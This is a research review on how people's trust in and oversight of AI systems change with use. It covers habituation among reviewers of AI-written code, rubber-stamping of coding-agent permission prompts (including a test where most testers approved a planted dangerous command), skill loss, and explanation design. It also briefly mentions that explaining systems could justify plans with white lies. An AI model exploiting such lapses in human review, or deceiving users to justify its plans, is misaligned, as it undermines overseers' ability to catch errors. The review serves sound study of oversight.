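Workplace studies include days when people don't use the system. In a diary study by Butler and colleagues, engineers with access to AI tools reported using them in only 56% of entries. When they hadn't used the tools, it was often because they had spent the day in meetings or writing plans. Participants in a laboratory session use the system throughout, so such sessions can exaggerate how quickly people learn about it.

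The main cost is losing participants, which can distort averages as well as shrink the sample.

| Study | Length | Entered | Analysed or finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardo and Seva | 3 days | 123 | 103 (84%) |
| Butler and colleagues | 3 weeks | 228 | 106 (46%) |
| Zafari and colleagues, pilot | 7 weeks | 75 | 13 (17%) |

After that pilot, Zafari and colleagues cut their study from seven weeks to seven days. They also replaced a prize draw with payment for correct answers, so the pilot's incentives, as well as its length, may have led people to drop out. The losses in the other two studies include people the researchers excluded as well as people who dropped out.

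The system may also change during a long study. Some of Butler and colleagues' engineers thought that Copilot's suggestions had improved over the three weeks, which could reflect an update, better prompts or easier work. Zafari and colleagues avoided this problem by writing PLANT's recommendations themselves. But they ran the study in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI-written text familiar, and people today might react differently to the same fault.

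Outside events affect people whether or not they use the system. In Butler and colleagues' trial, engineers in both groups became more convinced that they had unique technical skills, by almost the same amount. The researchers suspect that a stream of news about AI caused this. Without a control group, they might have attributed the change to Copilot. But a control group can't remove every outside influence, because people in it can find other tools. In Butler and colleagues' trial, a quarter of the engineers asked to avoid AI tools used them anyway. During Dillon's trial, ChatGPT was publicly available.

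### Skill loss that trust measures miss

De Jong (2026) argues in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that a long study with good measures of trust and reliance can still miss a slow decline in users' ability to do the work alone. Most experiments measure accuracy, reliance and calibration straight after people use a system. Studies that track trust for longer measure whether people rely on the system appropriately, not whether they could still reason without it. AI can improve results without improving the user. In one experiment that de Jong cites, language models raised people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy.

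Reliance rates can hide the loss, as a calculation shows. Suppose an inspector and her AI adviser judge 1,000 castings in the first month and another 1,000 in the sixth. The adviser is right 90% of the time in both months, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers.

| | Month one | Month six |
|---|---|---|
| Her first verdicts that are right | 90% | 80% |
| Switches when the adviser was right | 72 of 90 | 144 of 180 |
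| Switches when the adviser was wrong | 36 of 90 | 32 of 80 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 40% |
| Final verdicts that are right | 93.6% | 91.2% |

Her error rate has doubled, but both reliance rates are the same and her final accuracy has fallen by only 2.4 points. The foundry could detect the decline by scoring her first verdicts, if she still records them before seeing the advice.

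Evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe a study of doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Afterward, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to the study: it covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after AI adoption differed, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes cancer-treatment staff whose manual planning skills declined while an AI planning tool performed well, but that account relies largely on what staff reported.

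*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better in mathematics practice than students who had no AI, but scored lower once the help was removed. A tutor designed to guide students instead of giving them answers largely prevented the loss, which therefore depends on how people use the help.

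Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, show why the timing of a skill test matters. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot, and immediately afterwards judged new items alone. The chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot could explain the larger drop, so a test at the start of a session is a better measure of lasting skill. The study had no comparison group that never used the chatbot, so even a clear decline at the start of sessions would not have shown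 that the chatbot caused it.

Gan and Gan propose regular tests without the AI system, on new cases whose correct answers independent experts have established. If natural errors are rare, researchers can plant some. They should count false alarms as well as misses, and the standard index of sensitivity combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An inspector who catches 80% of defective castings and rejects 5% of sound ones has a *d′* of about 2.5. If she later catches the same 80% but rejects 20% of sound ones, her *d′* falls to about 1.7. She misses no more defects than before, but she has become worse at telling defective castings from sound ones.

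With 100 defective and 100 sound castings, one person's *d′* has a standard error of about 0.25. Two such tests could detect a fall of 0.8 but not one of 0.3, so the foundry would need to pool results from several inspectors to detect a slow decline. It should also record how often each inspector works without advice and ask her to estimate her own score, since she may not notice that she is getting worse. Inspectors who keep working without the adviser, or who start using it later, would provide a comparison.

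A better adviser may make these tests more necessary. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a highly informative automated checker stopped routine practice. It caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With a less informative checker, the organisation kept practising and caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, and the organisation with the better checker still had lower expected costs overall. The drop in errors caught matters most where people must take over at short notice.

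Some industries already require practice for this reason. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licences active. Gan and Gan suggest basing such minimums on the number of errors people need to catch unaided, not on hours worked.

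## Records and interviews from deployed systems

Trials that last for months tend to lose participants, but companies and open-source projects already keep long records of how people work with AI. Their software logs approvals and rejections during real work, without questionnaires. Several of these records show people approving more of an AI system's work as they gain experience. They may trust the system more because they have learned that its work is good. They may also be paying less attention to something they have seen hundreds of times (habituation), or have too much to check.

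### Reviewers of AI-written code

On the code-sharing site GitHub, programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests, which someone usually reviews before the changes go into the project. AI coding agents, which write code and carry out other steps on their own, now submit pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how people reviewed pull requests from five such agents over about seven months of 2025. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest with the latest.

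| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

In the remaining reviews, people commented without approving the code or formally requesting changes.

Between the first and second halves of their records, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between these halves, a smaller change than between the first and last tenths. Half of the reviewers had given 17 reviews or fewer, so for them a tenth of a record is only one or two reviews. The table therefore describes the group better than it describes any individual.

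The median time from opening a pull request to its review also grew, from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think that requests waited longer in a growing queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. But the log records only when each request opened and when its review arrived, not how long reviewers spent reading.

### Three explanations and the controls

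Yu and colleagues consider the same three explanations: calibrated trust, habituation, and a growing backlog that delays reviews and eventually makes people more likely to approve. After testing several simpler explanations, they favour habituation under a growing workload.

The agents' pull requests may have become easier to review. The median number of changed lines stayed about the same from month to month, although even a short change can be difficult to review.

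Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. In that case approval should rise with the date, whereas under habituation it should rise with the number of reviews a person has done. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each of 343 reviewers and found that approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. This is weak evidence against improvement, because each person's experience and the date increase together, and 17 reviews are too few to separate their effects. Experienced reviewers may also give agents clearer instructions, in which case the code they receive would improve as they gain experience.

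General leniency can't explain why reviewers approved a larger share of agents' pull requests over time, because they approved a smaller share of people's. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects for comparison. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for people's requests had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' requests was about 10 percentage points higher. However, the comparison uses monthly averages rather than following individual reviewers, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent requests in both periods.

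The low approval rate in January could also mean that reviewers began with too little trust in the agents and corrected this later. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* found that first experiences can anchor people's behaviour and cause temporary under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

Approval rose clearly only for Copilot, by 9.1 points. The smaller rises for Devin (3.8 points) and Codex (1.8) could be due to chance, so Copilot's code may have improved more. But among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot (9.8 points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7). Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers changed rather than any one agent. However, these figures come from only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the agents all received updates during 2025, so they may all have improved.

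The main argument for habituation is the fall in comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.556). Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more code but still inspect it as thoroughly as before.

But reviewers mostly comment to point out faults, so they usually write less when they approve code. If approvals never came with comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 comments throughout the study, the rise in approvals alone would lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. Reviewers do comment on some of the code they approve, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Even so, comments would fall whether the code had improved or the reviewers had become careless.

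To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know how good the code was. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 pull requests at the start of a study and another 100 at the end.

| | Start | End, if the code improved | End, if attention faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound requests she approved | 24 of 30 | 39 of 48 | 26 of 30 |
| Flawed requests she approved | 4 of 70 | 3 of 52 | 16 of 70 |
| Approval rate | 28% | 42% | 42% |
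| Share of approved requests with flaws | 14% | 7% | 38% |

Her approval rate rises by the same amount in both cases. If the code improved, she still catches flaws as well as before, and the project accepts fewer of them. If her attention faded, more than a third of what she approves is flawed. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell which column is closer to the truth. They say that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

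They recommend that teams rotate reviewers, show them how their approval rates are changing, and have someone else inspect the code after a long run of approvals. These second inspections could provide the missing measure of quality if the team also re-inspects some ordinary approvals for comparison.

### The wording of review comments

Careless reviewers might write vaguer comments before they start approving too much, which would give a team an early warning. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for this change in 10,104 comments from the same set of reviews. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how unpredictable the words were, how often comments referred to particular files, lines or names in the code, and whether comments asked a question or called for a specific action.

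None of the four measures declined significantly with experience. The share of comments that asked a question or called for an action was 73.3% in the first tenth of reviews and 70.7% in the last. Average comment length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, so reviewers wrote fewer words per review because they left fewer comments. This is consistent with reviewers finding fewer faults and dealing with each one as carefully as before. But the results don't rule out habituation. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, which leaves little to measure, and a reviewer who approves code without reading it may leave no comment to analyse.

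A follow-up with a more sensitive method did find a change. It used a language model to turn each comment into a list of 384 numbers, with similar comments getting similar lists. The average distance between a reviewer's early and late comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when the same person's comments were split at random. Reviewers changed in different directions, so the changes mostly canceled out in group averages.

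Yu and colleagues suggest using this distance to monitor habituation, but it may only reflect a change in the code being reviewed. Someone who reviews a login page in March and a payment system in June will write different comments however carefully she reads. The case for habituation would be stronger if the same people's comments on human-written code changed less over the same months. A model based on these distances could tell with 66% accuracy whether five comments came from the later half of a person's record, compared with 55% for always guessing the later half. However, the researchers trained it to recognise late comments, which are not necessarily inattentive.

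The timing was also the opposite of what they had expected. Changes in approval helped predict later changes in how specific the comments were, while specificity was little help in predicting approval. A team that waited for vaguer comments before checking its reviewers would probably check too late.

The follow-up confirmed the rise in approval, but it used the same data, so it isn't an independent replication. It describes the rise as small. The average change was a quarter as large as the typical spread of changes between reviewers.

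### Permission and interruption in Claude Code

Coding agents also run commands and read files as they work, and they often ask for permission first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, chose to approve all actions automatically. By default at the time, users had to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

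Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, describing the rise in interruptions as slight and pointing out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

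Either description could be right. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and many turns presumably need no correction, so even a user who watched constantly would leave most of them alone. The logs don't show how often people interrupt when the agent is going wrong, which is the rate that matters. An interruption also isn't always a sign of close supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32% and stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7%, they had received enough help to continue alone.

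Anthropic gives other possible reasons for the trends. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that require more input. New users start with manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to suit their preferences.

Some of the apparent change may also be a difference between heavy and casual users. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. The figures for early sessions also include people who tried the product briefly and left. Average trust in a survey can rise in the same way when sceptical inspectors drop out.

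Anthropic has better evidence of earned trust among its own employees, because it compared how often they intervened with how often Claude Code succeeded. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each task had succeeded, and its employees probably know the product better than most users.

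Task complexity also affects how much people supervise. When agents worked through Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. A user who approves a long task in advance may therefore trust the agent no more than someone who checks a one-line edit.

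### Approving actions without looking closely

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains stronger evidence of inattention. In the post, Anthropic argues for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most permission prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly.

Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to perform a single action but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic infers from the 97% that many people click through prompts by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would approve too. People may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach.

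One experiment tested a case in which approval was certainly wrong, which the usage logs lack. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring, and approving the prompt did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

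The decline is consistent with habituation, but habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of the testers missed the command even early on. They had no project of their own to protect in the study's test environment, and some may already have had the habit of clicking through prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline also comes from comparing different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

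From mid-August 2026, new sessions on several plans began in the automatic mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. If people approve fewer actions by hand after that date, researchers can't treat the drop as growing trust, because the default changed.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they check the code that agents write and seven types of action that agents take, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. A team therefore can't infer from careful code reviews that its developers also check what an agent does.

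Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

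Wu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Developers may watch the agent's output instead of checking each request, since 57% said they watched it and intervened when necessary. They may also have become habituated to repeated requests. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because respondents reported their own habits only once and the researchers didn't observe what they did.

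Some answers suggest that attention depends on risk. Developers were least likely to approve requests without careful review when the requests were to read sensitive files (21% often did so) and most likely when they were for access to the internet or other services (36%). Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, which suggests a reason other than trust or habituation. An approval log would not distinguish these approvals from confident ones.

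What people see before they approve an action may also affect how closely they review it. Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check, and they propose testing whether prompts that preview a command's effects would lead to closer review. Developers who inspect diffs may just be more careful, so only an experiment could show whether the preview itself helps.

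Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2.1%. So if a team's approval rate rises after several people join, the newcomers' habits may be the reason.

### Logistics experts who overrode correct advice

Researchers can ask people why they approve or reject something, which logs don't record. For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, Kahr and colleagues (2025) interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts clearly pointed out the system's flaws, yet their trust in it had grown over time.

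This combination is hard to find in an approval log, because someone who knows a system's faults and works around them can look the same as someone who has never noticed them. According to de Jong's summary of the study, long-term trust depended on transparency, consistency and the experts' concern for other people, as well as performance. According to a consultancy's summary of *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, being able to adjust the system's output also gave the planners a sense of control, and many saw the system as a tool that reduced their workload. The consultancy's summary is a marketing text, so these details are less certain than the main findings.

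Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system hindered trust and made it harder for the experts to control the system, see what it was doing and understand it. If approval fell after an update, a manager who had only the log might conclude that the new version was worse, when the planners were still learning how it worked.

The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, in order to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, according to the consultancy's summary, dispatchers changed efficient routes to suit truck drivers' preferences and avoid conflict. The usual formula counts every such change as under-reliance.

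Measured under-reliance depends on which advice counts as right. Suppose a system recommends 100 routes, each the most efficient available, and a dispatcher rejects 20 of them, 15 to spare a tired driver. If efficiency is the only goal, her under-reliance is 20%. If the drivers' welfare is also part of her job, she was right to reject those 15 and wrongly rejected only 5 of the remaining 85, or about 6%. Training her to follow the system more often would lower the 20% figure but could harm the drivers.

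Interviews also have weaknesses. People who have used a system for years may misremember how their trust began, and colleagues who disliked it may have left before anyone could interview them. Experts can also give a considered reason for an override they made out of habit. Researchers can reduce these problems by asking about specific recent decisions in the log. In the foundry, they could show the inspector five castings she approved in two seconds last week and five she spent longer on, and ask what she looked at each time. A short list of reasons next to the override button, including one for reasons unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, would let her record why she made each override at the time.

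## Fitting explanations to a user's expectations, preferences and mistakes

The logistics experts found their planning system harder to understand when its developers kept changing it. A system could be easier to understand if it explained only what each user doesn't already know, but it would have to estimate what she knows. Researchers have tried to use a user's expectations, ratings, mistakes and personality to work out what she needs.

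### Correcting the user's map

Early planning programs explained a plan using only their own information about the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues call this a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener believes. They propose model reconciliation, in which the system keeps an estimate of the user's mental model alongside its own model of the task. If a plan looks poor under the user's model, the system searches for the smallest correction to that model that would make the plan look best.

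Let cost(*p*, *H*) be the cost of plan *p* according to the user's model *H*, and best(*H*) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The plan will puzzle the user if cost(*p*, *H*) is greater than best(*H*). A set of corrections *E* explains the plan completely if

cost(*p*, *H* + *E*) = best(*H* + *E*)

Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest such set of corrections a minimally complete explanation. Every correction has to agree with the system's own model. They point out that without this rule, a system could justify its plans with white lies.

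Suppose a delivery robot in the foundry brings castings to the inspector. The trip takes three minutes through the corridor, four through the storeroom and five through the yard. The robot goes through the yard. Its map includes four changes that the inspector's doesn't: pallets block the corridor, someone has unlocked the storeroom, a new machine blocks the storeroom aisle, and the canteen has a new door. On Monday the inspector expects the robot to use the corridor. To explain its route, the robot only has to tell her about the pallets, because she already thinks the storeroom is locked, so the yard becomes the best route on her map.

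| | What the inspector believes | Route she expects | What the robot has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Corridor clear, storeroom locked | Corridor, 3 minutes | Pallets block the corridor |
| Tuesday | Corridor blocked, storeroom locked | Yard, 5 minutes | Nothing |
| Wednesday, after she sees the storeroom open | Corridor blocked, storeroom open | Storeroom, 4 minutes | A machine blocks the storeroom aisle |

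The robot has to update its estimate of her map as she learns. If it doesn't record on Monday that she now knows about the pallets, it will repeat the message on Tuesday, and she may stop reading its messages. Updating the estimate is harder on Wednesday, because the robot may be unable to detect that she saw the open door. Under its old estimate, she still expects the yard route, so it explains nothing even though she now has reason to think it is wasting a minute.

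A longer explanation on Monday would have prevented this. Chakraborti and colleagues define a minimally monotonic explanation as the smallest set of corrections that remains sufficient whatever else the user learns about the system's model. In this case, it would mention the pallets and the machine, but not the canteen door. In their tests on block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections and minimally monotonic ones contained three to five. The extra corrections help only when the user learns more, not when the situation changes. If someone clears the pallets, the robot has to correct what it told her earlier.

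In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked 22 people to play the robot's part. Each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can therefore give such explanations when they have a reason to be brief, but they don't seem to do so by default, at least with small maps and no time limit. Many also added written comments, and participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

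The method assumes that the user, once corrected, will find the best plan as reliably as the software does. An inspector who misjudges how long the yard takes may still be puzzled after a complete explanation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether a plan needs to be optimal before a system can explain it, and notes that for some systems with continuously changing quantities, no algorithm can always find the optimal plan. Searching for the smallest correction can also be slow. In one set of Chakraborti and colleagues' tests, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and 48 seconds to nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

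### When the user's beliefs are unknown

The larger difficulty is that a foundry can't give the robot each inspector's mental map. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) describes a system that sorts users into types instead. The system first asks a set of people which explanations they would need for a robot's actions to make sense to them, then groups people who need similar explanations. It infers a new user's type from the actions that puzzle them. In the paper's example of a rescue robot, one type of supervisor thinks refuelling is unnecessary and puddles can break the robot. If a new supervisor objects to the refuelling, the robot can explain about puddles before it drives through one.

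This avoids a lot of questions, but it works badly for anyone who fits none of the types. The system also accounts for what users learn from its explanations but not elsewhere, so an experienced inspector could outgrow her type without the system detecting it. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) assigns probabilities to what a user might believe, which suits this uncertainty better, but it leaves open how a system would learn those probabilities.

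Recent versions use language models to find the misunderstanding in what the user says. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025), a dialogue can correct the robot's model as well as the person's. The dialogue begins when the person interrupts or does something that contradicts the robot's predictions.

In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the arm can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model checks whether the robot's database contains such an object, whether the robot has located one nearby, and whether something prevents the action. It reports the first mismatch it finds. The user can then correct the system, for instance by saying that the microwave is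 open, and the system changes its record.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test conversations three times each. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of the failures caused by an unmet condition. Some errors came from odd labels in the database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised the share of unmet-condition failures explained correctly to 92%. The explanations usually matched the robot's records, but Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help users.

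A system that explains only when asked doesn't need a full model of the user, but it can miss mistakes the user doesn't ask about. The inspector on Wednesday would probably ask about the yard, but an inspector who wrongly believes that her adviser can detect gas bubbles may have no reason to ask, because nothing has surprised her yet.

### Updates that break what users have learned

Users also form expectations about where an AI system fails, and an update can make these expectations wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. After a year with a version that is 95% accurate, she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues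 to trust it on them when she shouldn't.

They tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. Workers could accept an AI system's recommendation or spend time getting the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working out the answer earned nothing. The system was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. Workers made money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

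Halfway through the 150 objects, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Teams did better than before if the update introduced no new errors, but teams that faced new errors did worse than those whose system stayed at 80%, because workers had to learn again when to trust the system.

A calculation with the same payments shows how large the damage can be. Suppose the old version's 20 errors per 100 objects are all on blue squares, and the worker accepts its advice on everything else. A compatible update fixes five of these errors. An incompatible update gets every blue square right but makes 15 errors on other objects.

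| Per 100 objects | Old version | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Earnings if the worker keeps her old rule | $3.20 | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| Earnings once she has relearned | | $3.40 | $3.40 |

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. The incompatible update in the table scores 81% (65 out of 80), yet it wipes out nearly all of the worker's earnings. Real updates can score lower. When the researchers retrained models that predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, accuracy improved but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%.

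Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the new version to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version handled correctly counts twice. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy considerably more.

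The alternative is to explain the update. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that team performance usually recovers after an update as users correct their mental models, but that recovery takes longer if they can't see how the system's reasoning has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested what to show users. Over five rounds, 280 participants corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid, and the system used each round's corrections to propose a new version. Most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them, while a control group got every update automatically. About a third of the control group's updates brought no improvement across the full set of boards.

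Which demonstration people saw made a large difference. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw a board on which the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had just given corrections on. Seeing their own board again helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board, and they rated it higher for showing the effect of their feedback. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between the groups.

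People who saw the most revealing boards also showed signs of better calibrated trust. At the end, participants could play for a cash bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. In this group, those who delegated had better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues did not find this difference in the other groups. But to find the most revealing board, the system needs a way to score each version. In the foundry, the supplier would have to run both versions on castings with known defects, then show the inspector the ones where the new version has started to fail.

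### Thumbs and wrong turns

Once a system knows what a user has misunderstood, it still has to choose what form the explanation should take. It could follow her stated preferences or use the form with which she makes the fewest mistakes. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in a driving simulator in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*.

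Participants directed a self-driving car through a city of seven by seven blocks with hidden roadblocks. At each junction, a digital agent suggested a direction and explained why with a sentence, a picture with important areas highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these referred to something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio, which the researchers had taught participants to treat as a sign of an error. After choosing a direction, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they wanted more explanations of that type.

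In the first experiment, 30 people completed nine drives, three with each type of explanation. They preferred sentences to pictures, and pictures to decision trees. They also followed wrong suggestions less often with sentences than with pictures (p = 0.002). Decision trees took longest to read but led to the fewest mistakes in a row, perhaps because they made it easier to see what had gone wrong. Silva and colleagues found no sign that people did best with the type they liked most.

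They then built a system that keeps two sets of counts for each participant, one of thumbs up and down and one of right and wrong turns. Each set gives a probability of showing each type of explanation. For a type with *n* uses, of which *b* had a bad outcome and *g* a good one, the system calculates

score = *b* × *n* / *g*

It divides each score by the number of types that have had at least one bad outcome, then negates the result. It converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum.

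| | Sentence | Picture | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Score | 2.5 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Score divided by 3, made negative | −0.83 | −3.33 | −2.22 |
| Probability | 75% | 6% | 19% |

This follows Silva and colleagues' written description. Their printed equation has *b* in place of *n*, which would give 59%, 13% and 28%.

The system mixes the two sets of probabilities according to the risk of a mistake:

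probability = λ × preference probability + (1 − λ) × performance probability

A neural network adjusted to each participant predicts which way they will turn. If it predicts the correct turn, λ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is 1 minus the probability it gives to the wrong turn. The system therefore follows people's preferences when they seem likely to choose correctly anyway.

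Suppose the table shows a participant's thumbs ratings, but she makes her fewest wrong turns with decision trees, so her performance probabilities are 19% for sentences, 6% for pictures and 75% for trees. At an easy junction where λ is 0.9, she has a 69% chance of getting a sentence and a 24% chance of getting a tree. At a risky junction where λ is 0.2, the chances are 30% for a sentence and 64% for a tree.

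Because the rule uses the number of bad outcomes and not just their rate, a frequently shown type builds up a worse score over time, even if it works best. If the rates in the table stayed at 20%, 50% and 40% and the system used only those counts, it would eventually show sentences about 62% of the time, pictures 15% and trees 23%, however much evidence it had. A user who never changes would therefore get many poor explanations, but the system would also keep retesting types that once failed, which helps if the user is still learning.

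### What participants' ratings rewarded

In Silva and colleagues' second experiment, 60 people each drove with the balanced system and with one alternative. Of these, 24 tried a system that considered only wrong turns, and 12 tried each of the other alternatives.

| Balanced system compared with | Thumbs up | Wrong suggestions followed | Steps beyond the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Fewer (p = 0.02) | Fewer (p = 0.02) | Fewer (p = 0.04) |
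| Wrong turns only | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Random choice | No clear difference | Fewer (p = 0.03) | No clear difference |
| Sentences only | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The system that fitted explanations only to users' preferences got higher ratings while people used it, but they also followed more wrong suggestions. The higher ratings were almost guaranteed, because a system that stops showing whatever gets a thumbs down will collect more thumbs up, whether or not its explanations help. Researchers therefore can't use the rating to judge a system designed to raise it. Participants also gave the rating right after choosing a direction, probably before they found out where it led, so it could hardly reflect whether an explanation had misled them.

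Participants tended to favour the balanced system over the one that considered only their preferences when asked afterwards how well each had accommodated those preferences. Silva and colleagues suggest that people cared more about finishing the drive than about getting the explanations they had asked for. The difference was not significant (p = 0.117), so the experiment doesn't show that people change their minds in this way. Participants did significantly prefer the balanced system to random choice (p = 0.04).

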